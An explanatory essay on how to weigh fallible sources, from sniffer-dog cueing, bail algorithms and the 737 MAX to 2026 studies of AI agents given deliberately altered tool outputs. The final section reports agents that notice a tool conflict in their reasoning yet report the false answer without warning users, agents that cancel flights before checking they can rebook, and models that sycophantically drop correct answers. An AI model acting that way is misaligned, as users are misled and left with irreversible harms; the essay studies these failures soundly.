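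Even when all three sensors are faulty, the faults are easier to catch if they differ. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau examined a flight on which blocked drain holes caused errors in all three airspeed systems at various times. The crew didn't notice the errors, but the aircraft's computers detected them and issued an alert that the systems disagreed. On Flight 888T, comparing sensors 1 and 2 could not reveal the fault because both had frozen at nearly the same angle.

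### Clever Hans and the drug dogs

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny, unintentional movements of the people around him. IAABC Foundation Journal's *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection* recounts that Hans could answer only when he could see the face of someone who knew the answer, and that Pfungst could not suppress his own cues even after he discovered them. Because Hans took his answers from the people around him, he could not independently confirm their sums.

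A dog handler can give similar cues. The journal describes a handler who walks quickly past clean objects, stops near the suspected one, turns his feet and shoulders towards it and shortens the leash. A dog that has learned to lie down for food may lie down when the handler crouches, and lying down may also be its alert. These are examples of cueing, in which the receiver's or handler's expectations influence the source's response.

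Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 teams of handlers and trained drug or explosives dogs. Each team did two sets of four searches, for a total of 144, and none of the areas contained a drug or an explosive. The researchers told the handlers that paper markers showed the location of a scent, and they hid sausages and tennis balls as decoys to attract the dogs. The four conditions were a marker only, a decoy only, a marker at a decoy, and neither.

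The handlers reported 225 alerts, about 1.6 per search, and all of them were false. When there was a marker, alerts clustered around it, and it influenced their location more than the decoys did. But the average number of alerts was the same in all four conditions, so the markers seem to have moved false alerts instead of adding to the total. Searches with no alerts were more common when there was no marker.

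The experiment didn't include handlers who expected to find nothing. According to the journal, every handler had heard that an area might contain up to three scents, which may have encouraged false alerts even without a marker. The researchers also counted the alerts that handlers reported instead of observing the dogs' behavior directly. Some handlers may have cued their dogs, while others may have mistaken an ordinary pause near the paper marker for an alert. In either case, a police officer who relied on the reported alert would count the handler's belief as evidence from the dog.

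DeChant, Ford and Hall knew of no earlier follow-up to that study when they wrote *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020). They tested 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams in three areas, the first two with one target each and the third with none. They told about half of the handlers in advance that there were exactly two targets and one empty area, and told the others nothing about the number of targets.

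This knowledge did not significantly affect false alerts in the empty area, where 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave at least one. It did change how the sport teams searched. Those without it spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at the handlers about three times as often. Eight sport handlers had already found both targets and should have known that none remained, but two of them still reported an alert.

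In a second experiment, 14 of the professional teams and all the sport teams did equally well whether or not the researcher who knew the target's location was watching. But that researcher was familiar with the Clever Hans effect, and a less careful observer might have given the location away.

These results don't overturn those of Lit and colleagues. Handlers who believe a scent is behind a particular piece of paper have a specific place to slow down and look, unlike handlers who believe only that there are two targets somewhere in three areas. The attempt to change expectations may also have failed, since both groups later reported similar beliefs about the third area. And the samples were small. With 19 sport teams in one group and 20 in the other, the margin of error on the difference in false alerts is about 31 percentage points either way, so the true effect could still be large.

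It is therefore reasonable to believe that a handler's specific suspicion can affect where a team reports an alert. The evidence doesn't show how often this happens in real searches, or whether a vague expectation has any effect. It also can't show whether handlers cued the dogs or misread them. Scoring the dogs' alerts from video, separately from the handlers' calls, as Mallikarjun and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two. Both studies of handler beliefs found many alerts where there was no target, which would be a serious problem even if nobody had cued the dogs.

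### What a cued alert is worth

Suppose a dog alerts to 80% of targets and 10% of non-targets when its handler doesn't know where the targets are. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the rates rise to 90% and 45% when the handler already suspects a car, an alert on that car has a likelihood ratio of only 90 ÷ 45, or 2.

If the suspicion rests on a tip that gives the car a 20% chance of containing drugs, the prior odds are 1 to 4. An officer who uses the blind ratio of 8 gets odds of 8 to 4, or 67%. The correct odds are 2 to 4, or 33%. The officer has counted the tip twice, once in the prior and again through its effect on the handler and the dog.

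The dog also seems to have improved, because it now finds 90% of the drugs instead of 80%, so records that show only successful finds would hide the problem. The dog's silence is still useful. An uncued dog's silence multiplies the odds of drugs by 0.22 and a cued dog's by 0.18, so the officer should take silence slightly more seriously when the dog walks on despite the handler's suspicion.

### Reports that already contain the prior

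A report can repeat the receiver's own beliefs even without an accidental cue. Suppose a family doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease and says so in a referral. The specialist starts from that figure, runs a weak test that comes out positive, and replies that the chance is now 20%. The odds have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, so the test had a likelihood ratio of 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25.

A doctor with no other information should adopt the 20%. A doctor who mistakes the reply for separate evidence might multiply the two sets of odds and get 1 to 36, or less than 3%, becoming less worried even though the test pointed towards the disease. Counting a prior twice exaggerates it in whichever direction it leaned, so if the starting figure had been 90% and the specialist's reply 95%, the same mistake would have given 99.4%.

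Networks of sensors can make this mistake repeatedly. Suppose two radar stations each measure a ship's position once, with a variance of 1 and therefore a precision of 1. The first station sends its estimate to the second, which merges it with its own and correctly claims a precision of 2. The second sends the merged estimate back, and the first adds this 2 to its own 1, although its own measurement is already in there. If they keep going, the claimed precision grows with every message:

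| Message | Station that receives it | Claimed precision | Correct precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | First | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Second | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | First | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | Second | 13 | 2 |
| 6 | First | 21 | 2 |

After six messages, the first station calculates a variance of about 0.05 for its estimate, but the true variance is about 0.53 because the messages add no information to the two original measurements. If the ship then turns, the station may reject correct new readings because they are too far from its estimate.

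The solution is to pass on only the new evidence. After the first message, the second station subtracts the precision of 1 that it received from its total of 2 and sends back only its own measurement. The first station then also reaches 2, and neither has anything more to send. With probabilities, the sender divides the posterior odds by the prior odds and reports the result, which is the likelihood ratio. The specialist would write that the test multiplied the odds by 2.25, and any doctor could multiply their own prior odds by that number.

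Gammelli and colleagues recommend that robots exchange innovations, the gaps between readings and predictions, instead of full estimates. Innovations from different robots are closer to independent, though they can still overlap if, for example, the robots use the same faulty map. Subtraction also requires a record of who sent what. In a large network, where an estimate may return to its sender indirectly, covariance intersection is a safer fallback because receiving the same information again never increases the precision it reports.

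### Blinding, tracing and testing for overlap

Blinding the people near the source, as in the deer-disease trial, is the best protection against cueing. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a trial with explosives dogs, neither the handler nor the operator knew which box held the target, and the handler stood with his back to the dog. The operator watched by video and entered the dog's choice into a computer, which turned on a green or red light so that the handler could reward a correct alert at once.

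Real searches are harder to blind because suspicion is often the reason for calling the dog. Police could still have the dog sniff several parked cars without telling the handler which one they suspect. If they can't, they should measure the dog's performance with handlers who do have a suspicion, so that they use the ratio of 2 rather than 8. With human experts, the receiver can ask for an opinion on the raw evidence before revealing anything else. For example, a radiologist might describe a scan before reading the patient's history.

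If the source answers questions, the receiver can vary the wording, for example by asking once whether a photograph shows a crack and once whether the part is sound. A source that confirms whichever answer the question suggests is repeating the receiver's expectation, as AI language models can also do with their users. Asking the same model ten times in the same words won't reveal this, because the question contains the same cue each time.

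Tracing reports to their origins can reveal shared faults and repeated priors. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same dataset. Each consultant may misread the data in a different way, so hearing from several can reduce the effect of those mistakes, but even a thousand consultants can't correct an error in the data. Two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled photographs may also make the same mistakes. For each report, the receiver should find out what data the source used, which other reports it had seen and what prior it started from.

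Tracing won't reveal every connection, so the receiver should also test the errors for overlap on cases with known answers. It has to examine targets and non-targets separately, because any two good sources will agree on most cases simply by being right. Suppose that two dogs each miss 20% of targets. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same target in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. If they both miss 12%, the error correlation is

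ρ = (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

The two dogs then both alert to 72% of targets. If each also has a false-alarm rate of 10%, with the same correlation of 0.5, they both alert to 5.5% of non-targets. Two alerts therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 13, compared with 8 for one alert and 64 for two independent ones. The second dog is still useful, but a receiver who assumed independence would overstate the odds by a factor of almost five.

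Detecting this overlap takes many known targets. Out of 50 targets, two dogs with independent errors would both miss about 2, while these dogs would both miss about 6. Chance could easily hide that difference, so a receiver with only a few dozen known targets should assume some overlap between dogs that learned from the same trainer and samples.

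## Deciding when to overrule the source

A receiver can measure a source carefully, allow for shared errors, and still disagree with it. For example, a bail judge may feel sure that a defendant will turn up for trial, while a risk score points to detention. The judge then has to decide whether to follow the score.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The classic comparison of human judgement with fixed rules is the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In the clinical method, a person considers the information and forms a judgement, while in the statistical method a fixed rule, such as an equation, turns the information into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls the statistical method mechanical. In his book, Meehl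 counted between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the much larger set of studies that had built up since. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. A later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the clinicians' share at no more than 5% of 136 studies. In many studies the two methods were about equal, so the usual argument for mechanical prediction is that it is cheaper and no less accurate. Clinicians did relatively badly when they had interviewed the person, even though the interview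 gave them extra information.

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, so any sensible person would overrule it. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. If a fresh fracture is 500 times less common among people on their way to the cinema than among similar people staying at home, the odds fall to 9 to 500, a chance of about 2%.

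A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule the equation because the fact is certain, its effect is obvious, and the equation ignores it. Meehl worried that clinicians would think they had found such exceptions far too often. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust described a rule that detected progressive brain damage from test scores with 83% accuracy. Experienced clinicians who saw the rule's answer and were free to depart from it were only 75% accurate.

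### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Recruits stayed about 25% longer once the test was in use, a useful gain in jobs where the median worker leaves after 99 days.

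The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

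To check whether those managers had only weak green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. At the firms that measured output, the exceptions did not bring in noticeably more productive workers.

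The study has no record of job offers, so some apparent exceptions must be cases where the green applicant said no. But the pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less. The study also compares managers who make more exceptions with those who make fewer, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

### Bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release a defendant before trial. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

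Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everybody went free. They did the same for defendants below each risk score to estimate the points system's expected results at any release rate. They could then compare each judge with the system at the judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge didn't look bad merely for being lenient.

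The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the system's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the system, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Releasing everyone would have led to a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people the judges released.

That leaves 10% of judges, or about six people, who beat the system. The margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. But skill does seem to vary. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

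The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the points system lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors in the pretrial report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release was charged with serious violence. In a survey, the better judges put more importance on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The better judges didn't overrule less often or at different risk scores. Experience and political affiliation didn't distinguish them, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the "better" group includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of matching or beating the system.

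Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in September 2025 with the same headline results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also finds that judges often override recommendations and that a subset of judges outperform the recommendations. It reports a laboratory study in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm. The review rates the evidence as weak and cites an assessment that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies it covered.

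People can also fail to overrule a recommendation when they should, which limits how much protection the option to overrule provides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

Radiologists should be good at combining an AI's prediction with their own knowledge, since they have the patient's history and the AI often has only the image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without the patient's history, and with and without probabilities from CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers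 scored every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The classifier alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and a statistical combination of its output with a radiologist's reached 0.88. Yet seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the classifier was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the classifier lacked.

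The researchers fitted a formula to the way the radiologists updated:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^0.26

For independent evidence, both exponents should be 1. If a radiologist gives a condition a 20% chance, and the prediction is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the correct probability is 69%, but the formula gives about 34%.

Underweighting good advice wastes some of it, but wouldn't by itself make the radiologists worse. They did worse in some cases because they also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a suspicious shadow and think disease is 60% likely, while the classifier's estimate is 30% and the base rate is 10%. A radiologist who treats that estimate as independent evidence becomes more worried, because 30% is above the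 base rate. But if the classifier has already taken the shadow into account, an estimate of only 30% is probably evidence that the shadow is less serious than it looks, and the radiologist should become less worried. The researchers estimate that the radiologists' way of updating moved them in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the predictions. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably identified them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which the people who judged their own accuracy most realistically gained more. For the rest, it was usually best to give a case either to the classifier or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction. A better classifier would change how many cases go to each, but the errors in combining their judgments would remain.

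### A rule for overruling

One plausible rule is to overrule a source because of information it lacks or independent signs of a fault, but never merely because its answer is surprising. The broken-leg case satisfies this rule, but many of the bad decisions above do too. For example, the hiring test had no access to the manager's interview, and the points system didn't use the defendant's address.

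The missing information must also be strong enough to change the decision. Suppose that a risk score puts a defendant's chance of misconduct at 15%, and that detention is right only above 30%. A new fact would need a likelihood ratio of

(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) = 2.4

To justify overruling the recommendation, a fact would have to be 2.4 times as common among defendants who go on to offend or abscond as among those who don't. A fact that is 1.2 times as common would raise the risk only to 17.5%. The comparison must also be between defendants with similar scores, because the score may already reflect the fact indirectly. A judge who can't say roughly how strong a fact is, or how anyone would know, should leave the recommendation alone.

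The rule works better for faults. Take an alarm with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, and suppose that a broken one sounds half the time whatever happens. Its likelihood ratio depends heavily on the chance that it is broken:

| Chance that the alarm is broken | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95 |
| 1% | 63 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 50% | 2.8 |

A modest suspicion of a fault therefore removes most of the alert's force, and the receiver should move back towards the prior.

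The ban on surprise is too strict. Surprise is just a low prior, and Bayes' rule gives the prior its proper weight. With F as the cost of a false alarm and M as the cost of a miss, the receiver should decline to act on an alert whenever

prior odds × likelihood ratio < F ÷ M

Suppose a phone app identifies a song as a nightingale's, and this alert has a likelihood ratio of 95. In a Kent wood in May, where the prior might be 5%, the alert raises the probability to 83%. In central London in December, when nightingales are in Africa, the prior might be one in a million, and the alert raises it to about 1 in 10,500. The listener should reject the app's answer in London because a nightingale there is so unlikely, even without finding a fault in the app. An alert's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, so a source that gives false alarms 1% of the time cannot multiply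 the odds by more than 100.

A receiver can get this wrong by counting the season twice, if the app already uses the date and location, or by trusting a feeling of surprise that has no good track record. If a receiver gives an event a 1% probability and a source with a likelihood ratio of 20 reports it, the posterior is 17%. But if the events that this receiver rates at 1% actually happen 10% of the time, the correct posterior is 69%. A receiver that overrules the source at 17% would be rejecting the report because of its own overconfidence, much as a badly tuned innovation gate rejects good readings.

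The receiver should record every proposed overruling and the reason for it. Better still, it could let the source's answer stand in a random half of them. If the question is yes or no and mistakes in each direction are equally bad, overruling is worthwhile when the receiver is right in more than half of these cases. It takes about 200 cases with known outcomes to distinguish a receiver who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing, which is one reason people can overrule badly for years without finding out.

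Deferring to the source in every disagreement is no safer than always overruling it, because a receiver that always defers will never catch a faulty source. Language models sometimes defer in this way when they abandon correct answers after being challenged.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances the following March, killing 157.

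On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in under a second while the right one stayed near 15. An airliner can't change its angle of attack that fast, so the jump was a sign of a fault. The right sensor's reading was a second, independent sign, but MCAS didn't check for either.

A different Lion Air crew had flown the first aircraft the night before, with the same fault. The captain compared the two main displays with a standby instrument and concluded that the left display was wrong. The crew then switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail and landed safely, even though Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They based their decision to overrule the system on an instrument that didn't depend on the faulty sensor, rather than on a feeling that the aircraft was behaving strangely.

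Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stay off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. A disagreement between two sensors reveals a fault but not which sensor has it, so the software stops acting on either. Turning MCAS off is a good response here because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Comparing the sensors would not have caught the fault on Flight 888T, where two sensors froze at the same angle.

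### Cameras, radar and lidar

When a car's camera indicates a clear road and its radar indicates an obstacle, the car's software has to determine how to respond. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its main models in North America in 2021 and relies on cameras. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) make cars less safe, because the car can't determine which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses cameras, radar and lidar.

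Tesla's argument had some technical basis. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI at the time, showed examples of the older system slowing for a bridge because its radar had too little vertical resolution to distinguish a bridge from a stopped vehicle. Camera-only Teslas have also done well in independent tests, including a 98% score from the European safety body Euro NCAP in 2022 for the Model Y's driver-assistance and crash-avoidance features. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in camera-only cars, at first with a safety monitor on board.

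Removing radar from Teslas did not end false braking. American regulators opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints about unexpected braking in recent Teslas, many of them built without radar. In October 2024 they opened another into four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in sun glare, fog or dust, where radar should help. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles. Waymo opened motorway rides to the public that November, though Musk had cited its absence from motorways as evidence of sensor conflict.

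None of this evidence isolates the effect of the sensors. Waymo also uses detailed maps and limits where its cars drive, and its study compares those cars with human drivers rather than camera-only cars. A fair test would compare cars with and without radar on the same roads, with equal effort put into the software for each.

In theory, though, the question of which sensor wins has an answer. The car should multiply their likelihood ratios, using the values for the current conditions. Suppose that an obstacle has a prior of 1 in 1,000:

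| Situation | Camera indicates a clear road | Radar indicates an obstacle | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, under a bridge | 0.02 | 2 | 0.004% |
| Fog, open road | 0.6 | 90 | 5% |

The disagreement is the same in both rows, but the car should drive on under the bridge and slow down in the fog. (The ratios are invented to fit a camera that misses little except in fog and a radar that gives many false alarms only near bridges.) By Good's theorem, an extra sensor can't hurt a car that has these values, but Musk's worry makes sense for a car that doesn't. A company may be better off without radar until it can work out when the radar is unreliable.

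### When the receiver's own model is wrong

A receiver that overrules a source relies on its own model of the situation, which may leave something out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem for a robot taking orders from a human. Only the structure of the argument applies to narrow sources, because people understand what they ask for, they may have the right to decide, and their orders partly determine the goal instead of reporting a fact.

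Milli and colleagues analyze a model in which a human knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and a robot learns what the human wants from the orders. The robot can obey each order literally, or it can estimate the human's preferences from all the orders so far and take the action that best satisfies them. They prove that, if the robot's model is right, the best version of the second policy never does worse on average than literal obedience, and does better unless the human always gives the best order. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains by departing from orders, although the robot also takes longer to learn the preferences.

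The result reverses when the model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a robot chooses routes by time and price alone. It can take 20 minutes for £4, 30 minutes for £6 or 40 minutes for £8. The middle route is halfway between the others in both time and price, so no weighting of the two could make it the single best. If the owner orders it because it runs along the sea, the robot will treat the order as a mistake. In the researchers' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still gained from their independence. A designer who is unsure which features matter is therefore safer including more of them.

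They also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. One type of robot, which picks the preferences that make the orders most probable, should nearly always agree with the first order it gets. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and checks whether it would have chosen the same action using its model fitted to each order separately. If it often wouldn't have, the model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

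Before a receiver overrules a narrow source, it can test its own judgment by following the source for a while and recording how often it would have overruled the source. Suppose validation has shown that the source is wrong in 5% of cases on a yes-or-no question, and the receiver would have overruled it in 30%. Out of every 100 cases, at most 5 of the 30 changes could be corrections, so at least 25 would be new mistakes. The receiver can work this out before it learns the answer to any of the cases, provided that the 5% error rate still holds.

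## How language models weigh the tools they use

A language model also receives signals when it searches the web or runs a program. Developers call it an agent when it works in steps, choosing which tools to call and reading what they return. In 2026, several research groups gave agents faulty tools to see how much weight they gave the results.

Only some of those tools are narrow sources. A code executor, which runs a program and returns the output, is clearly one, because it calculates exactly without understanding what the numbers are for. A classifier is another. A sub-agent, a second language model that does part of the task, understands the request about as well as the agent does, so relying on it is more like relying on a colleague. A search engine falls in between, since a program ranks the pages but people wrote most of them.

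### Tools with altered outputs

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools whose output had been altered. In the web search test, agents answered 418 factual questions while another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. For example, an agent looking up the German chancellor found pages naming Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. The sub-agent supplied summaries of papers and novels, each with one false main claim. The code executor worked on 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. In half the problems, they also reversed the sign.

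The adoption rate is how often an agent used the false content in its final answer after a tool had returned it. The override rate is the same figure for items that the model usually got right without the tool. The averages were:

| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

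Agents adopted absurd errors less often, but they still adopted some. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. When the code executor's answers were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, agents adopted 24.5% of them.

The models differed most with the code executor, with adoption ranging from 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Larger models were generally more resistant, though not with every tool. The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to four frontier models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%.

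### How much of this is a mistake?

Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose an agent gets 90% of sums right on its own, and a code executor normally gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 runs. When their answers differ, the executor is right about 99% of the time, so the agent should give up its own answer. This policy means the agent will also give up its answer on the rare occasions when the executor is wrong. Deferring to search is reasonable in a similar way for facts that change, because a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training.

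The search test was also harsh. Every search on a question returned the same false answer, so an agent that searched again to check the answer seemed to find confirmation. Real websites copy one another's mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one.

Agents have less excuse for adopting the absurd answers, because a positive number raised to a power can't be negative, so a minus sign proves the answer wrong. They adopted fewer answers with the wrong sign, which suggests that they respond to such clues, but not reliably enough.

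The code executor's fault was also easy to diagnose. Running the same sum again didn't help, because the error factor stayed the same throughout each problem. But an agent could have used one line of code to print the number 1. If the output was 1.3, the agent could have corrected its answer by dividing it by 1.3. This is the dipstick test from the fuel-gauge example.

### Noticing a fault and reporting the answer anyway

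Agents often seemed to notice that something was wrong. Nearly every model ran more code when the outputs were false. Two of the models, versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, make their full reasoning available. Yang and colleagues examined the runs in which these two ended up giving the code executor's false answer. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of those runs, and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. (Some of the "conflicts" were only remarks about rounding or formatting.)

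Across search and code, agents that adopted a false answer warned the user in only 4.2% of cases. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, gave about two thirds of those warnings, and the rate without it was 1.5%.

Failing to mention a disagreement with a tool seems worse than deferring to the tool. An agent that can't tell whether it or the tool is right may have to pick one, but it can still mention the disagreement in a sentence so the user can check.

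Whether models adopt a number also depends on how it arrives. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false outputs when the code executor returned them. They adopted only 1.8% when the same outputs came in the user's message, so they were able to reject the numbers in most cases. The executor's prompt told agents to use it, which some may have treated as an instruction to report whatever it returned. It made little difference whether search results and summaries came from a tool or the user.

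Agents also sometimes notice a problem too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but in the other a single change, such as a failed tool or conflicting evidence, means that it should stop and report the problem. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. A model's success at completing tasks was a poor predictor of whether it would stop when it should. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before finding that they couldn't book the replacement.

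### A classifier as a tool

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) is the closest test of a true narrow source. In it, agents had to sort research papers into 40 subjects. They could call a graph neural network as a tool, a classifier that learns from the citations between papers. The tool returned a predicted subject with a confidence figure and, through a separate call, an anomaly score meant to flag papers it had probably misclassified.

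The agent, which used the small model Qwen2.5-7B, gave the classifier's answer 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. It could make six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made only one, to get the label, so it never saw the anomaly score. Among models able to use the tool, agreement with the classifier rose with size, from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 98% for one with 7 billion.

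Wang and Vemuri call this blind obedience, but the accuracy figures make it look fairly sensible:

| Share of linked papers on the same subject | Agent with classifier | Classifier alone | Agent with no tool | Agent that can look up linked papers' subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% | 13% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% |

The classifier was much better than the model's own judgement in every row, so copying it was much better than ignoring it. In the last row, looking up the subjects of linked papers worked even better, but that column comes from a separate agent with a different tool.

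Choosing the best method for each paper with hindsight would have raised overall accuracy from 48% to 66%. Without hindsight, the researchers gained almost nothing when they tried to predict when to drop the classifier. They estimate that the available clues could recover at most about 3 to 6 of those 18 percentage points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which departed from the classifier more often, did worse than the classifier alone, like the hiring managers who made many exceptions to their test.

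The agent's main fault was deferring to the classifier without checking its output. This happened to work with this classifier, but the agent would have copied a broken one just as closely. Because the agent nearly always agreed with the classifier, it also added almost no information, so a person who consults both is effectively getting a single opinion.

### When a tool is worse than none

By Good's theorem, free evidence shouldn't make a receiver worse off, but it can if the receiver misjudges the source. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this harm by keeping the agent, its instructions and its tools the same and changing only whether the tool returned correct information, misleading information or nothing. One task in the table used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, with answers scored from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched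 the correct answer. The other was a small trial on school maths problems, in which the misleading calculator was wrong by about 10%.

| Task and model | Correct information | Nothing | Misleading information | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Maths with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 52 | 14 | 55% |

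The last column follows from the other three. If a tool works properly on a share q of tasks and misleads throughout the rest, an agent that always uses it does better than one without it when

q > (score with nothing − score with misleading information) ÷ (score with correct information − score with misleading information)

GPT-4o could already answer more of the questions correctly, so a good search tool could fix fewer of its answers and a bad one could make more of them wrong. A stronger model therefore needs a more reliable tool, unless it is also better at detecting an unreliable one.

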